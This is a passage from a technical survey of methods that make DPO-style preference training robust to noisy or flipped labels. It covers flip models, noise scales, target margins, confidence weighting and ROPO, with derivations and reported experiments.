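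At the start of training, when every $p$ is one half, $w$ equals $\eta$ for every label and the loss is exactly cDPO with $\varepsilon=1-\eta$. As the margins spread out, $w$ rises for labels that match the model's ranking and falls for the others. If RE-PO recomputes $w$ for each batch and $\eta$ is above one half, the update always favours the response labelled as preferred. The gradient weight is $w(1-p)-(1-w)p$, which simplifies to $w-p$, the same as in FA-DPO, and is positive because $w$ is larger than $p$. *RE-PO* instead describes the second term of the loss as reversing the update when $w$ is close to zero. A doubtful label loses nearly all its influence but still pushes the model weakly towards the response labelled as preferred. If the model ranks the pair the other way, that is because of what it learnt from other comparisons.

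The reliability $\eta$ is a property of the annotator, not the pair, so RE-PO gives each of the 227 annotators in the MultiPref dataset a separate value. Its main experiments use versions of UltraFeedback that don't identify annotators, so it treats all the labels as coming from a single annotator. In that case $\eta$ is one value for the whole dataset, and the noise model is uniform noise with a learnt rate. The posterior $w$ still differs between pairs, but only because the margins differ, so two pairs with the same margin get the same $w$ even if one consists of short answers and the other of very long ones. FA-DPO can treat them differently because $\varepsilon$ depends on length.

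The approach extends to losses other than DPO. RE-PO computes the loss for the recorded label and for its reverse, subtracts the first from the second, and applies the logistic function to get $p$. For DPO, this difference equals $m$. The same calculation gives a $p$ for losses that don't come from a probability model, though the resulting objective can differ from the original.

*RE-PO* proves that the estimated reliability converges to the true one from any starting value strictly between 0 and 1. The likelihood, as a function of $\eta$ alone, has a single peak, and EM reaches it. But the theorem assumes unlimited data and a perfectly calibrated language model, one whose $p$ is already the true clean probability. Xu and colleagues' second theorem is its counterpart and has the same limitation. *RE-PO* acknowledges that a badly misaligned starting model could give wrong labels high confidence.

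### PLC-DPO and its three states

PLC-DPO, from August 2026, sorts each label into a mixture of three states, called clean, flip and tie. It first standardises the implicit margin using a running mean $\mu$ and running variance $v$ of the margins seen in recent batches:

$$z=\frac{m-\mu}{\sqrt v}$$

with a floor under $\sqrt v$ to avoid dividing by a number near zero. It then gives each state a score:

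$$\text{clean: } \log\pi_c+\frac{z}{\tau_{\text{dir}}}\qquad \text{flip: } \log\pi_f-\frac{z}{\tau_{\text{dir}}}\qquad \text{tie: } \log\pi_t-\frac{|z|}{\tau_{\text{tie}}}$$

The constants $\pi_c$, $\pi_f$ and $\pi_t$ are starting preferences for the three states, and the two temperatures $\tau$ set how quickly the scores change with $z$. Exponentiating the scores and dividing each result by the sum of the results gives three weights that add up to one.

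Each state has its own loss. The clean state uses the DPO loss, $-\log\sigma(m)$, and the flip state uses the DPO loss on the reversed label, $-\log\sigma(-m)$. The tie state uses $\log(1+e^{|m|})$, which is smallest at a margin of zero and so pushes the margin between the two responses toward zero. PLC-DPO averages the three losses using the weights, which it treats as constants when computing the gradient because the model could otherwise lower its loss by changing which state a label belongs to.

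Two safeguards limit the correction. During the warm-up, the first 7% of training in the default settings, the loss is plain DPO. After that, the loss for each pair is

$$(1-\gamma C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}+\gamma C\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{PLC}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{PLC}}$ is the weighted average of the three losses. The strength $\gamma$ rises on a schedule to at most 0.85. The confidence gate $C$ is 0 when the three weights are equal and 1 when a single state has all the weight.

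When the three states have equal starting preferences, the gate makes the tie state weaker than it appears. At $z=0$ each state has a weight of one third, so the gate is closed and the pair receives the ordinary DPO loss. Further from zero, the clean or flip state dominates. The tie loss can dominate only if $\pi_t$, the starting preference for the tie state, is larger than the other two constants. *PLC-DPO* does not include these constants in its list of settings.

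Unlike RE-PO, PLC-DPO can push the model away from a pair's label. For example, if the running mean is 0.2, the standard deviation is 0.25 and a pair's margin is −0.3, then $z$ is −2. The model gives the label a 43% chance, only slightly below even, but with equal starting preferences and the default temperatures the flip state gets 99% of the weight. At full strength, the gradient weight is then about −0.27, compared with 0.57 for DPO and 0.32 for FA-DPO with $\varepsilon=0.2$.

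Subtracting the mean can also make $z$ negative when the model agrees with the label. In the same example, a pair with a margin of 0.1 has $z=-0.4$, and its largest weight, 0.63, goes to the flip state. A large negative $z$ shows only that the margin is far below average, but *PLC-DPO* interprets it as the model contradicting the label. Luo and colleagues also rescale the margins in RW-DPO, but they leave out the subtraction so that a negative value always means disagreement.

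The full name of PLC-DPO uses the word "posterior" loosely, because the scores don't come from a model of how labels arise. *PLC-DPO* calls the resulting weights routing signals, not calibrated probabilities. A flip weight of 0.63 means that the scores support reversing the label more than any other action, not that 63% of such labels are wrong.

### How much one label can reveal

Even a perfect language model would misjudge many labels. Luo and colleagues consider a detector that knows the true reward gap $\Delta$ of a pair and must decide from one label whether a flip occurred. If flips and clean labels are equally common, even the best possible detector is wrong as often as the Bradley–Terry model favors the lower-reward response at that gap, because a clean label that contradicts the gap looks the same as a flip. When flips are rarer, the detector needs a larger gap to conclude that a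 label was flipped. At a flip rate of 0.2, a label that contradicts the true gap is more likely to be a flip than a clean draw only if the gap exceeds 1.39.

Finding every flip in a dataset of $n$ comparisons requires gaps on the order of $\log n$. For 60,000 comparisons, $\log n$ is about 11, and at a gap that large clean labels would agree 99.998% of the time. On ordinary pairs, these methods can therefore change the average influence of bad labels but can't reliably identify individual ones.

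RW-DPO gives every comparison its own reliability weight, equal to $1-\varepsilon$, and does not predict it from features. Because that many free weights could fit any dataset, Luo and colleagues add a penalty for moving a weight away from 1. After an initial DPO fit, the weight stays at exactly 1 unless the model's prediction contradicts the label by more than a set number of standard deviations. Past that threshold the weight falls, and because the penalty has a maximum, it can reach 0, which reverses the label completely. They prove that the method finds the correct reward direction and the detectable flips even when a fixed share of labels is wrong. The proof assumes that rewards are linear in known features, that most gaps grow faster than $\log n$, and that the initial fit's reward direction is already roughly correct.

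### What each method assumes

| Method | What differs between pairs | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| FA-DPO | Flip probability, predicted from length, text probability and margin | Flips are equally likely in both directions and depend only on these features. Learning $\varepsilon$ needs the correct $p$, and learning $p$ needs the correct $\varepsilon$. |
| RE-PO | Posterior chance that the label is right | Each annotator, or the whole dataset if annotators are unknown, has one flip rate for all pairs. The model's $p$ is calibrated. |
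| PLC-DPO | Weights for the clean, flip and tie states | A margin far below the running average is a sign of a reversed label. There is no model of how labels arise and no guarantee. |
| RW-DPO | A free reliability weight | Most labels are right, and the initial DPO fit ranks most pairs correctly. The guarantee also needs linear rewards and very large gaps. |

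## How do variable noise scales and target margins represent uneven noise?

The flip methods keep the Bradley–Terry curve and add a chance that the label is reversed afterwards. A variable noise scale changes the curve, so the same reward gap leads to a less predictable choice in some comparisons than in others. Target margins enter the loss in almost the same place, but they set how far apart the two rewards should be, not how reliable the label is.

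### Unequal noise in older models

Thurstone's 1927 model already allowed for uneven noise. Each response leaves a normally distributed impression, and some responses leave more variable impressions than others. If the two impressions are independent and have standard deviations $v_1$ and $v_2$, the labeller prefers the first response with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1-r_2}{\sqrt{v_1^2+v_2^2}}\right)$$

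where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Thurstone called this Case III. Suppose the reward gap is 2. If both standard deviations are 1, the labeller picks the better response 92% of the time. If one response is a rambling answer whose impression has a standard deviation of 3, the figure falls to 74%. Thurstone's simpler Case V makes all the standard deviations equal and so loses this feature.

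The matching extension of the Bradley–Terry model divides the reward gap by a noise scale $s$, which gives $p=\sigma(\Delta/s)$. Statisticians call this model heteroscedastic, meaning that its variance is unequal. Earlier work mostly used it to model differences between people. *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (2019) gives each person a separate noise level and covers both the Bradley–Terry model and Case V. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) uses such models as baselines and gives each annotator a precision, $1/s$. An annotator with a precision near zero chooses almost at random and has little influence on the fitted rewards. The methods below attach the scale to the prompt or the pair instead.

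### How a scale differs from a flip

A larger noise scale moves every choice probability towards one half, and so do random label flips. The table shows the share of ordering errors under a scale of 2 and under a 20% flip rate. The two shares are nearly equal at a gap of 2.

| Reward gap | Scale 1, no flips | Scale 2, no flips | Scale 1, 20% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 43.8% | 42.7% |
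| 1 | 26.9% | 37.8% | 36.1% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 26.9% | 27.2% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 11.9% | 21.1% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 1.8% | 20.0% |

With a scale of 2, the error rate still approaches zero as the gap grows, but it takes twice the gap to reach the same rate. With flips, the error rate never falls below 20%. A scale therefore suits a labeller who finds a comparison hard but would notice a big enough difference, while flips suit misclicks, which are just as likely when the better answer is obvious.

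*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) models language models' choices as a mixture of Bradley–Terry choices and fair coin tosses. This sets the same kind of floor on the error rate that Christiano and colleagues used for human labellers. The paper presents the coin toss as a response to difficult choices, but its formula makes a coin toss equally likely in every comparison.

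The two kinds of noise also lead to different gradient weights for surprising labels. The loss $-\log\sigma(m/s)$ has the gradient weight $\sigma(-m/s)/s$. If the model scores the labelled winner 4 units below the loser, the weight is 0.98 for DPO, 0.44 with a scale of 2, and 0.05 for FA-DPO with a flip probability of 0.2. At 8 units below, the scaled weight rises to 0.49 and the FA-DPO weight falls to 0.001. A scale limits the weight of every label on a noisy pair, but the labels that the model contradicts most still get the largest weights.

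A scale also does not stop the overshoot on pairs with a single label, because the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. With a scale of 4, the weight at a margin of zero is 0.125, a quarter of DPO's. At a margin of 4 it is 0.067, compared with 0.018 for DPO. So a large scale makes updates smaller than DPO's at first but larger once the margin has grown. This follows from the model, because a given win rate implies a larger reward gap when choices on a pair are very noisy.

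### Adaptive preference scaling

*Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Hong, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives each pair its own scaling factor, $\tau$. Like a noise scale, $\tau$ divides the reward gap, but it also multiplies the loss. Unlike a noise scale, it is larger for clear pairs than for ambiguous ones.

The derivation comes from distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model against the worst case within a set of possibilities. Here the set belongs to a single pair. An imagined adversary picks a number $a$ between 0 and 1 and charges the model $a$ times the loser's reward minus the winner's. The adversary pays a penalty, with strength $\tau_0$, for moving $a$ away from one half, and a fixed limit stops $a$ from moving too far. The standard way to handle such a limit is to add a multiplier to the penalty. Writing $\tau$ for $\tau_0$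 plus this multiplier and solving for $a$, Hong and colleagues obtain the loss

$$\min_{\tau_0\le\tau\le\tau_{\max}}\;-\tau\log\sigma(m/\tau)+\rho\tau$$

where $m$ is the estimated reward gap, winner minus loser, and $\rho$ is a constant that the developer chooses. They add the upper limit $\tau_{\max}$ to keep the factor finite. For a fixed $m$ this is a convex problem in one variable, so a few steps of Newton's method solve it for each pair during training. The factor plays no part once the reward model is trained.

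One can solve the problem by hand by setting the derivative with respect to $\tau$ to zero. The derivative is $\rho$ plus the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $\sigma(m/\tau)$, so this fixes the entropy and therefore the ratio $|m|/\tau$. With $\rho=-0.58$, for example, the ratio is 1, so $\tau$ equals $|m|$ where the limits allow. The gradient weight is then 0.27 when the model agrees with the label and 0.73 when it disagrees, however large the gap. DPO's weights at gaps of 4 and −4 are 0.02 and 0.98. The adaptive loss therefore keeps separating pairs that are already far apart. But $\tau$ depends only on the size of the gap, so a clear pair gets the same factor whether its label is right or wrong.

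Hong and colleagues also derive the gap that their loss fits when one pair has a great many labels. It is $\tau\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, where the factor $\tau$ goes to its lower limit if the labels are split and to its upper limit if they mostly agree. This is the wrong response to uneven flips, because it treats disagreement as a sign that the responses are close. In the earlier example of careful and careless annotators, both groups of pairs had a true gap of 1.39, but the observed probabilities were 0.77 and 0.59. With $\rho=-0.58$ and limits of 0.1 and 5, which Hong and colleagues use to plot their loss, the fitted gaps are 6.0 and 0.04. DPO gives 1.21 and 0.36, so adaptive scaling exaggerates the difference between the two groups.

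Hong and colleagues designed the method to make the reward function more flexible, and they say that their use of robust optimisation has a different purpose from robustness to a change in the data. They tested the method on simulated robots, with labels computed from the true rewards. With it, the best policy's highest return rose from 2,724 to 2,875 on one task, from 2,918 to 3,177 on another and from 1,325 to 1,692 on the third. They also trained Llama-2 7B to summarise posts and hold dialogues, with Claude 2 as the judge, and the adaptive version of DPO had a higher win rate than DPO on both tasks. A variant with a different penalty on $\tau$ won 56.0% of dialogue comparisons against the starting model, compared with 53.4% for DPO. The learned factors rose with the true reward difference on the robot task and with annotators' confidence ratings on the summaries. The models and the judge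 are now old, and none of these tests added wrong labels.

### Target margins from scores and ratings

A target margin $\gamma$ changes the loss to $-\log\sigma(m-\gamma)$. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) introduced ODPO, which sets each pair's margin from the difference in quality between the two responses. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) defines this margin as a constant times an increasing function of the winner's score minus the loser's. When the margin is zero, ODPO is the same as DPO. In a summarisation test with margins set from human ratings, ODPO's summaries beat human-written ones more often than DPO's did, on average across sampling temperatures.

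When the margin $\gamma$ is positive, $\sigma(m-\gamma)$ can't be the probability of the label, because its values for the two possible labels sum to less than 1. Suppose the first response leads by 1 and the margin is 1. The formula gives 0.50 for a label that favours the first response and 0.12 for a label that favours the second. The missing 0.38 is the probability that neither response makes a better impression by more than 1. Rao and Kupper's 1967 extension of the Bradley–Terry model treats such cases as ties, but a dataset that has dropped its ties has no such outcome. Khorasani and colleagues likewise describe their own margins as surrogates for an event, not as a likelihood.

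The margin also widens the fitted gaps, because the probabilities of the two possible labels don't sum to 1. A pair whose labels favour the first response 74% of the time has a fitted gap of 1.05 under DPO. Subtracting a margin of 1 from whichever response wins raises the gap to 1.71. This calculation doesn't estimate how many of the labels are wrong.

The source of a margin determines what it implies about noise. If an annotator picks a winner and then rates it "much better", the margin always supports the label. If the annotator misread the question, the mistake therefore has more influence on training. For example, when the model scores the labelled winner 1 unit below the other response, the gradient weight is 0.73 without a margin and 0.98 with a margin of 3. Methods that use such ratings assume that people are right when they express a strong preference.

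Ratings collected separately are more useful because they can contradict the label. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, derive a margin from such ratings and call the method RDPO, for rating DPO, which is unrelated to rDPO, the flip correction. They add a multiple of each response's rating to the reward that the language model should maximise. Repeating the DPO derivation gives $-\log\sigma(m-\gamma)$, with $\gamma$ proportional to the winner's rating minus the loser's. If the ratings favour the response that the label rejected, $\gamma$ is negative. With $\gamma = -2$ and the labelled winner again 1 unit behind, the weight drops from 0.73 to 0.27.

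Reversing the label in RDPO also reverses the margin, so the probabilities of the two labels sum to one. The margin shifts the fitted gap by $\gamma$. It serves as extra evidence about the reward, and the label noise is still ordinary Bradley–Terry noise.

Viano and colleagues' second method, ML-RDPO, does contain a noise model, but for the ratings. It assumes that the rating gap equals the true reward gap plus normally distributed error with variance $V$, which leads to

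$$-\log\sigma(m)+\frac{(g-m)^2}{2V}$$

where $g$ is the rating gap. The second term gives each pair a finite target even when it has only one label. With $g=2$ and $V=1$, the loss is lowest at a margin of 2.11. The variance is the same for every pair, so the rating noise is uniform. Against the starting models, RDPO and ML-RDPO had the two highest average win rates among the methods that Viano and colleagues compared.

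MMPO, which Khorasani and colleagues use as a baseline, turns strength into a soft label instead of a margin. With their settings, it sets the probability that the label is correct to 90.0%, 98.8% or 99.9% for the three strength ratings. This is exactly cDPO with flip rates of 10%, 1.2% and 0.1%, so the strength rating determines each pair's noise rate.

A developer without ratings can take the margin from a model. *ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trains reward models to judge role-playing dialogue, and sets the margin to the same network's log-probability for the preferred response minus its log-probability for the rejected one. The network is also trained further to write such dialogue, on the assumption that a model that writes it well can also judge it. The margin is negative if the network assigns the rejected response a higher probability, so doubtful labels lose influence.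 However, because the formula adds up log-probabilities over all the words, a long rejected response produces a large margin whatever its quality.

### Margins that change during training

γ-PO, the dynamic target margin method of Sun and colleagues, also uses the model's own preference margins. It divides a fixed total target margin among up to 256 pairs from the current and recent batches, so the average stays at a base value $\gamma_0$. Raising a pair's target margin $\gamma_i$ raises its loss at the rate $\sigma(\gamma_i-m_i)$, which is small when the model's margin $m_i$ strongly favours the labelled response. Minimising the average loss therefore shifts target margin towards those pairs and away from pairs that the model scores as close or ranks against the label. A penalty of strength $\lambda$ on unequal shares keeps the target margins from becoming extreme. Computing them takes twenty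 quick updates per training step and lengthens training by less than 1%.

The solution has the form

$$\gamma_i\;\propto\;\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\gamma_0}{\lambda}\,\sigma(\gamma_i-m_i)\Big)$$

Since $\sigma$ lies between 0 and 1, the largest margin can be at most $e^{\gamma_0/\lambda}$ times the smallest. For Llama-3, Sun and colleagues list $\gamma_0=0.4$ and $\lambda=10$, so the largest margin can be only about 4% above the smallest. If the 0.4 is a multiple of $\beta$, which was 10, the largest can be about 1.5 times the smallest. γ-PO is meant to suppress noise from ambiguous pairs, but it changes their influence only a little. Contradicted labels still get the largest gradient weights. At a base margin of 0.4, the weight is about 0.92 for a pair with $m=-2$ and 0.17 for one with $m=2$.

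Sun and colleagues argue that γ-PO amounts to label smoothing that is stronger on ambiguous pairs. Their formula for the equivalent smoothing rate includes the change in margin, $\gamma_i-\gamma_0$, as a factor. When the model ranks a close pair as labelled, γ-PO lowers the margin, which makes the smoothing rate negative. This happens because the formula sets the two losses equal, but lowering the margin reduces the loss, while smoothing a label that the model agrees with increases it.

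Their test with flipped labels doesn't show that γ-PO corrects for noise either. They applied γ-PO to SimPO, a relative of DPO without a reference model. SimPO uses the average log-probability per token as the reward and gives every pair the same margin. It is unrelated to SymPO, the symmetric-loss method. Using Mistral-7B, they averaged three win rates from two benchmarks. γ-PO's advantage over SimPO was 2.1 points with no added flips, 1.4 with 10% of labels flipped and 1.6 with 20%. An advantage that comes from handling flips should grow as flips are added. They also tested a uniform correction, whose advantage rose from 0.2 points with no added flips to 1.0 at both flip rates.

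### UNM-DPO: a scale and a margin together

The methods so far use either a scale or a margin. Khorasani and colleagues combine the two in UNM-DPO (uncertainty-normalised margin DPO), from September 2026. Every prompt $x$ has a noise scale $s(x)$, and the annotator's rating of 1, 2 or 3 serves as the target margin. There are two versions, which differ in whether the scale also divides the margin:

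$$\text{advantage-only (AO): } -\log\sigma\!\Big(\frac{m}{s(x)}-\gamma\Big)\qquad\text{whole-residual (WR): } -\log\sigma\!\Big(\frac{m-\gamma}{s(x)}\Big)$$

With a margin of 1 and a scale of 2, AO requires the implicit margin to exceed 2, because it measures the target in units of noise. WR requires it to exceed 1 whatever the scale, and a larger scale only softens the penalty for missing the target. If $s$ is 1 for every prompt, both versions become DPO with fixed margins.

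Khorasani and colleagues train a small network in four steps to predict the scale from the prompt, because the data can't determine a separate scale for each prompt.

1. They split the prompts into five groups and train five auxiliary language models, each on four of the groups, with fixed margins and no scale.
2. They compute the implicit margin of every comparison using the auxiliary model that never trained on its prompt. A model that had seen the prompt might simply have memorised the label.
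3. They fit the scale network to all these margins by minimising the WR loss, plus a small penalty on scales far from 1. The network sees a compressed embedding of the prompt and, in some runs, its subject area. It never sees the responses.
4. They freeze the scales and train the final language model. Neither the auxiliary models nor the network is needed afterwards.

The network's scales must lie between 0.5 and 2, and their geometric mean over the training prompts is fixed at 1. An earlier version learned the scale and the language model together without fixing the mean. Nearly all of its scales drifted to the upper limit, and their average was 1.99. Most implicit margins fell short of their targets, and dividing a shortfall by a larger scale reduces the loss.

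Because of the same tendency, the final network learns to raise the scale on prompts where the auxiliary model falls short of the target margin and to lower it where the model exceeds the target. Suppose an annotator calls a response "much better", for a target of 3, and the auxiliary model puts it ahead by 1. The pair pushes the scale up even though the model and the annotator agree on the winner. A wrong label would also push the scale up, as would a generous rating or a prompt that is hard for the model. Khorasani and colleagues therefore do not equate the fitted scale with annotator noise. They also show that two prompts with identical shortfalls or surpluses can end up with different scales, so a spread in the scales isn't evidence of uneven noise.

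Response length can also distort the scale. The implicit margin sums contributions from every token, so it tends to vary more on prompts whose responses vary more in length. Khorasani and colleagues construct two prompts with the same target margin and the same average reward per token, and prove that the one with more variable lengths gets the larger scale. Their length-normalised version, ULNM-DPO-WR, divides each response's log-probability ratio by its number of tokens before taking the difference. It then multiplies the result by a constant, 18.2 for HelpSteer3, to restore the margin's usual size. It fits new scales to the normalised margins but reuses the same auxiliary models.

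### What the learned scale adds

Khorasani and colleagues trained Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer3, which has 36,299 comparisons after ties are removed. They used a reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, to compare each model's responses with those of a DPO model of the same size. The table shows win rates on 800 prompts that they had not used to choose between methods.

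| Method | Margin | Scale | 1B win rate | 8B win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-margin DPO | From ratings | Constant | 50.6% | 54.8% |
| ODPO | From ratings | Constant | 51.4% | 52.8% |
| MMPO | None (soft labels) | Constant | 49.1% | 45.8% |
| SimPO | Same for all pairs | Constant | 51.2% | 58.9% |
| UNM-DPO, AO | From ratings | Learned | 56.9% | 53.3% |
| UNM-DPO, WR | From ratings | Learned | 55.9% | 55.8% |
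| ULNM-DPO-WR | From ratings | Learned | 61.5% | 65.3% |

The length-normalised method did best at both sizes, but it differs from DPO in three ways. To isolate the effect of the learned scale, Khorasani and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with the same margins and length normalisation but a constant scale of 1. Its win rate against DPO was 56.56%, compared with 65.31% for the learned-scale model. Against the constant-scale model, the learned-scale model had a win rate of 57.69% (95% confidence interval 54.31% to 61.00%). A different judge, GPT-4.1, compared all three models with GPT-4-Turbo on the AlpacaEval prompts. The length-adjusted win rates were 21.6% for the learned-scale model, 17.8% for the constant-scale model and 16.4% for DPO.

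Without length normalisation, the benefit of the scale is less consistent. Fixed-margin DPO is the constant-scale control for both AO and WR. At 1 billion parameters, the learned scale added 6.3 points to AO and 5.3 to WR. At 8 billion, it added 1.1 points to WR but lowered AO by 1.4. The 8-billion-parameter WR model used scales from the smaller auxiliary models, which may have limited its performance.

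The main results all come from one training seed, and their confidence intervals account only for the choice of test prompts. The γ-PO baseline shows how much two nearly identical runs can differ. Khorasani and colleagues gave it a base margin of 0.02 and subtracted only each pair's deviation from that base. With their settings, γ-PO's margin formula limits these deviations to about 0.00004, so the loss is practically the same as DPO's. Yet at 1 billion parameters, this model won 54.6% against DPO on the 800 prompts, with an interval that excludes 50%, and 47.3% on a separate set of 400. The gain from the learned scale is larger than that, but it needs repeating with other seeds. Khorasani and colleagues trained three earlier variants of the method with two seeds, and the win rates were within a point of each other.

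The auxiliary models also require a lot of training. For the 8-billion-parameter model, they took 1,133 training updates in total, compared with 150 for the final model and 150 for each baseline. Khorasani and colleagues don't compare methods at equal total training compute.

One of those earlier variants casts doubt on whether the benefit has much to do with noise. Its scale network was trained to predict how much annotators' ratings of a pair varied, but on held-out prompts the predictions had a correlation of only 0.015 with the actual variation. A 1-billion-parameter WR model that used these scales still had a 54.4% win rate against DPO on the 800 prompts, close to the 55.9% of the main WR version. A run with the learned scales shuffled between prompts would help to show whether it matters which prompts get large scales.

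The baselines also omit cDPO and rDPO. The closest baseline is MMPO, a form of cDPO with three flip rates, and it did no better than DPO. These experiments therefore can't show whether a learned scale improves on a single flip rate for the whole dataset.

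## Can weighting pairs by confidence correct wrong labels?

Weights are easy to add to DPO because each one only multiplies the loss of a comparison. Many methods use them to reduce the influence of doubtful labels. Whether weighting can correct wrong labels depends mainly on whether reversing a label would change the comparison's weight.

### The weight-ratio result

Suppose one pair has a great many labels, and a share $q$ of them name the first response. Give each of those labels the weight $w_1$, and each label that names the second response the weight $w_2$. If $\hat\Delta$ is the model's estimate of the reward gap, first response minus second, the average loss is

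$$-q\,w_1\log\sigma(\hat\Delta)-(1-q)\,w_2\log\sigma(-\hat\Delta)$$

Labels for the first response push the estimate up with a total strength of $q\,w_1\,\sigma(-\hat\Delta)$, and the others push it down with a strength of $(1-q)\,w_2\,\sigma(\hat\Delta)$. The two balance at

$$\hat\Delta=\log\frac{q}{1-q}+\log\frac{w_1}{w_2}$$

*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* derives this formula. The first term is the gap that plain DPO fits. The weights affect the result only through their ratio.

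In the earlier example, careless annotators flipped 35% of their labels, which reduced a clean preference probability of 0.80 to an observed 0.59. A developer who distrusts these annotators might give all their labels a weight of 0.1. Because the weights are equal, $w_1/w_2=1$ and the fitted probability is still 0.59. Getting back to 0.80 requires odds of 4 to 1 instead of 1.44 to 1, so labels favoring the first response need 2.78 times the weight of labels favoring the second. Calculating that ratio requires knowing $p$, which the developer is trying to estimate.

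If a pair has only one label, giving it a small weight doesn't prevent the overshoot described earlier. A model flexible enough to fit every pair separately would learn a wrong label completely, even with a weight of 0.01.

### What a weight can do without depending on the label

A weight based on response length, annotator identity or the absolute size of the margin is the same whichever response is labeled as preferred. Such a weight can't correct flipped labels in a fully flexible model with unlimited data, but it can help when the model is less flexible or data is limited.

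Weighting pairs by confidence can reduce random error. The careful and careless annotators described earlier favour the better response in 77% and 59% of their labels. If each group supplies the same number of labels, weights of 0.9 and 0.3 make a combined vote as reliable as an unweighted vote with about 43% more labels.

A small weight also slows memorisation. If a single comparison determines a margin, gradient descent with a weight of one quarter needs about four times as many small steps to reach the same margin. Developers usually stop training long before the margins become extreme, so the delay affects the final model.

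Finally, weights change the compromises that a limited model makes. A model that can't distinguish the two groups fits a single probability of 0.68 without weights, 0.725 with weights of 0.9 and 0.3, and 0.77 if the developer drops the careless annotators altogether. Such weighting brings the estimate closer to the true 0.80 but can't reach it, because the careful annotators make mistakes too.

Reducing the weight of unreliable comparisons can also make the compromise worse. In the earlier example with three responses, where readers flipped 40% of labels in comparisons that included A, a plain Bradley–Terry fit wrongly puts B ahead of A by about 0.4. If comparisons with A get a weight of 0.2, B's lead grows to about 0.75. The comparison between B and C has more influence and moves B up towards its true distance from C, while the flipped labels still keep A's score too low.

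### Weights that depend on the label

Reversing a label changes the sign of the implicit margin $m$, so a weight calculated from $m$ depends on the label and can shift the fitted gap.

A simple choice of weight is $\sigma(m)$, the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. If training treats this weight as a constant when computing each gradient, the gradient weight becomes $\sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m)$. The sigmoid loss that Nishimori and colleagues use has the same gradient weight, so the two methods train the model identically, and neither recovers the size of the gap. With this choice, $w_1/w_2$ in the formula above would equal $e^{\hat\Delta}$, and no finite gap satisfies the equation unless $q=\tfrac12$.

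FA-DPO can also be read as a weighting method, since its gradient weight is DPO's multiplied by a fraction. With $\varepsilon=0.35$ and the correct $p=0.80$, that fraction is 0.407 when the better response is labeled as preferred and 0.146 when the worse one is, which gives the ratio of 2.78 that the formula requires. Positive weights can therefore correct flips on average without reversing any labels, but only if the flip probability is right.

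### ROPO: a weaker loss and a filter

Liang and colleagues, who published ROPO at the ICML conference in 2025, combine a label-dependent weight with filtering. They add a sigmoid term to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ROPO}}=c\,\big(-\log\sigma(m)+\alpha\,\sigma(-m)\big),\qquad c=\frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}$$

The gradient weight is $c\,\sigma(-m)\,(1+\alpha\,\sigma(m))$, which is DPO's weight multiplied by a factor that rises with the model's confidence in the label. The constant $c$ scales the largest weight to 1. At $\alpha=14$, the value used in the main experiments, the weight is 1.00 for a label the model gives a 50% chance, 0.54 for one at 10% and 0.28 for one at 1%. DPO's weights for the same labels are 0.50, 0.90 and 0.99.

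Weighting pairs by confidence reduces the influence of the labels to which the model assigns the lowest probability, but it does not recover the clean probabilities. With unlimited labels, the fitted probability would be 0.97 for the careful annotators and 0.87 for the careless ones, while the true probability is 0.80 for both. Both fitted gaps are too large, but they are less unequal than DPO's, with a ratio of 1.9 instead of 3.3.

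ROPO's second step drops the comparisons with the highest losses. Liang and colleagues give every comparison a weight between 0 and 1 and fix the sum of the weights. They prove that the best weights are then all 0 or 1, with the zeros on the highest-loss comparisons. ROPO drops 20% of comparisons by default and alternates between training and filtering.

Liang and colleagues argue that their sigmoid term separates flipped labels from clean ones better than the DPO loss does. But for any given model, both losses fall steadily as $m$ rises, so they rank the comparisons identically and would drop the same 20%. Any advantage must come from training a better model. In a test with Llama-2-7B on summaries of Reddit posts, flipped labels made up 60% of the highest-loss fifth when the model was trained with ROPO, and about 34% when it was trained with DPO.

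Even at 60%, two fifths of the dropped comparisons had unflipped labels. Filtering by loss also removes the surprising but genuine labels that keep a Bradley–Terry estimate finite.

ROPO samples new responses from the model for each dropped comparison so that the prompts aren't lost as well. It pairs each of the two original responses with each new one, always labels the original as the winner, and keeps the pair with the lowest loss. This labeling assumes that the original responses are better than anything the model now writes.

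Liang and colleagues flipped labels at random and compared ROPO with four other methods, including IPO, which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one. The table gives their results for Mistral-7B, as judged by GPT-4. They compared the models trained on UltraFeedback with an older OpenAI model, and the summarisation models with the dataset's preferred summaries.

| Method | UltraFeedback, 0% flipped | 20% | 40% | Summaries, 0% flipped | 20% | 40% |
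|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% | 63.0% | 56.8% | 49.6% |
| IPO | 88.5% | 87.3% | 82.9% | 62.0% | 57.0% | 45.2% |
| rDPO | 87.0% | 84.5% | 83.2% | 62.4% | 54.4% | 52.6% |
| cDPO | 76.3% | 63.6% | 58.9% | 59.4% | 56.6% | 49.4% |
| ROPO | 91.1% | 88.6% | 87.7% | 79.0% | 77.8% | 75.8% |

ROPO's lead over DPO grows with the flip rate on both tasks, which is consistent with it handling flips. But it was already 16 points ahead on summaries with no added flips. Liang and colleagues attribute that lead to errors in the original labels, but ROPO also trained on newly generated responses and gained from extra passes through the data. With 20% of labels flipped, its win rate on summaries rose from 68.8% after one pass to 77.8% after three, while DPO's fell from 56.8% to 48.6%.

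On UltraFeedback with 40% of labels flipped, the new loss alone raised the win rate from 82.7% to 86.3%. Adding filtering raised it to 88.1%, and adding the new responses lowered it slightly to 87.7%. The new loss gave about twice the improvement that filtering did, both in this test and with 20% of labels flipped, although Liang and colleagues call filtering the most effective part of ROPO.

### A weight network trained on paraphrased prompts

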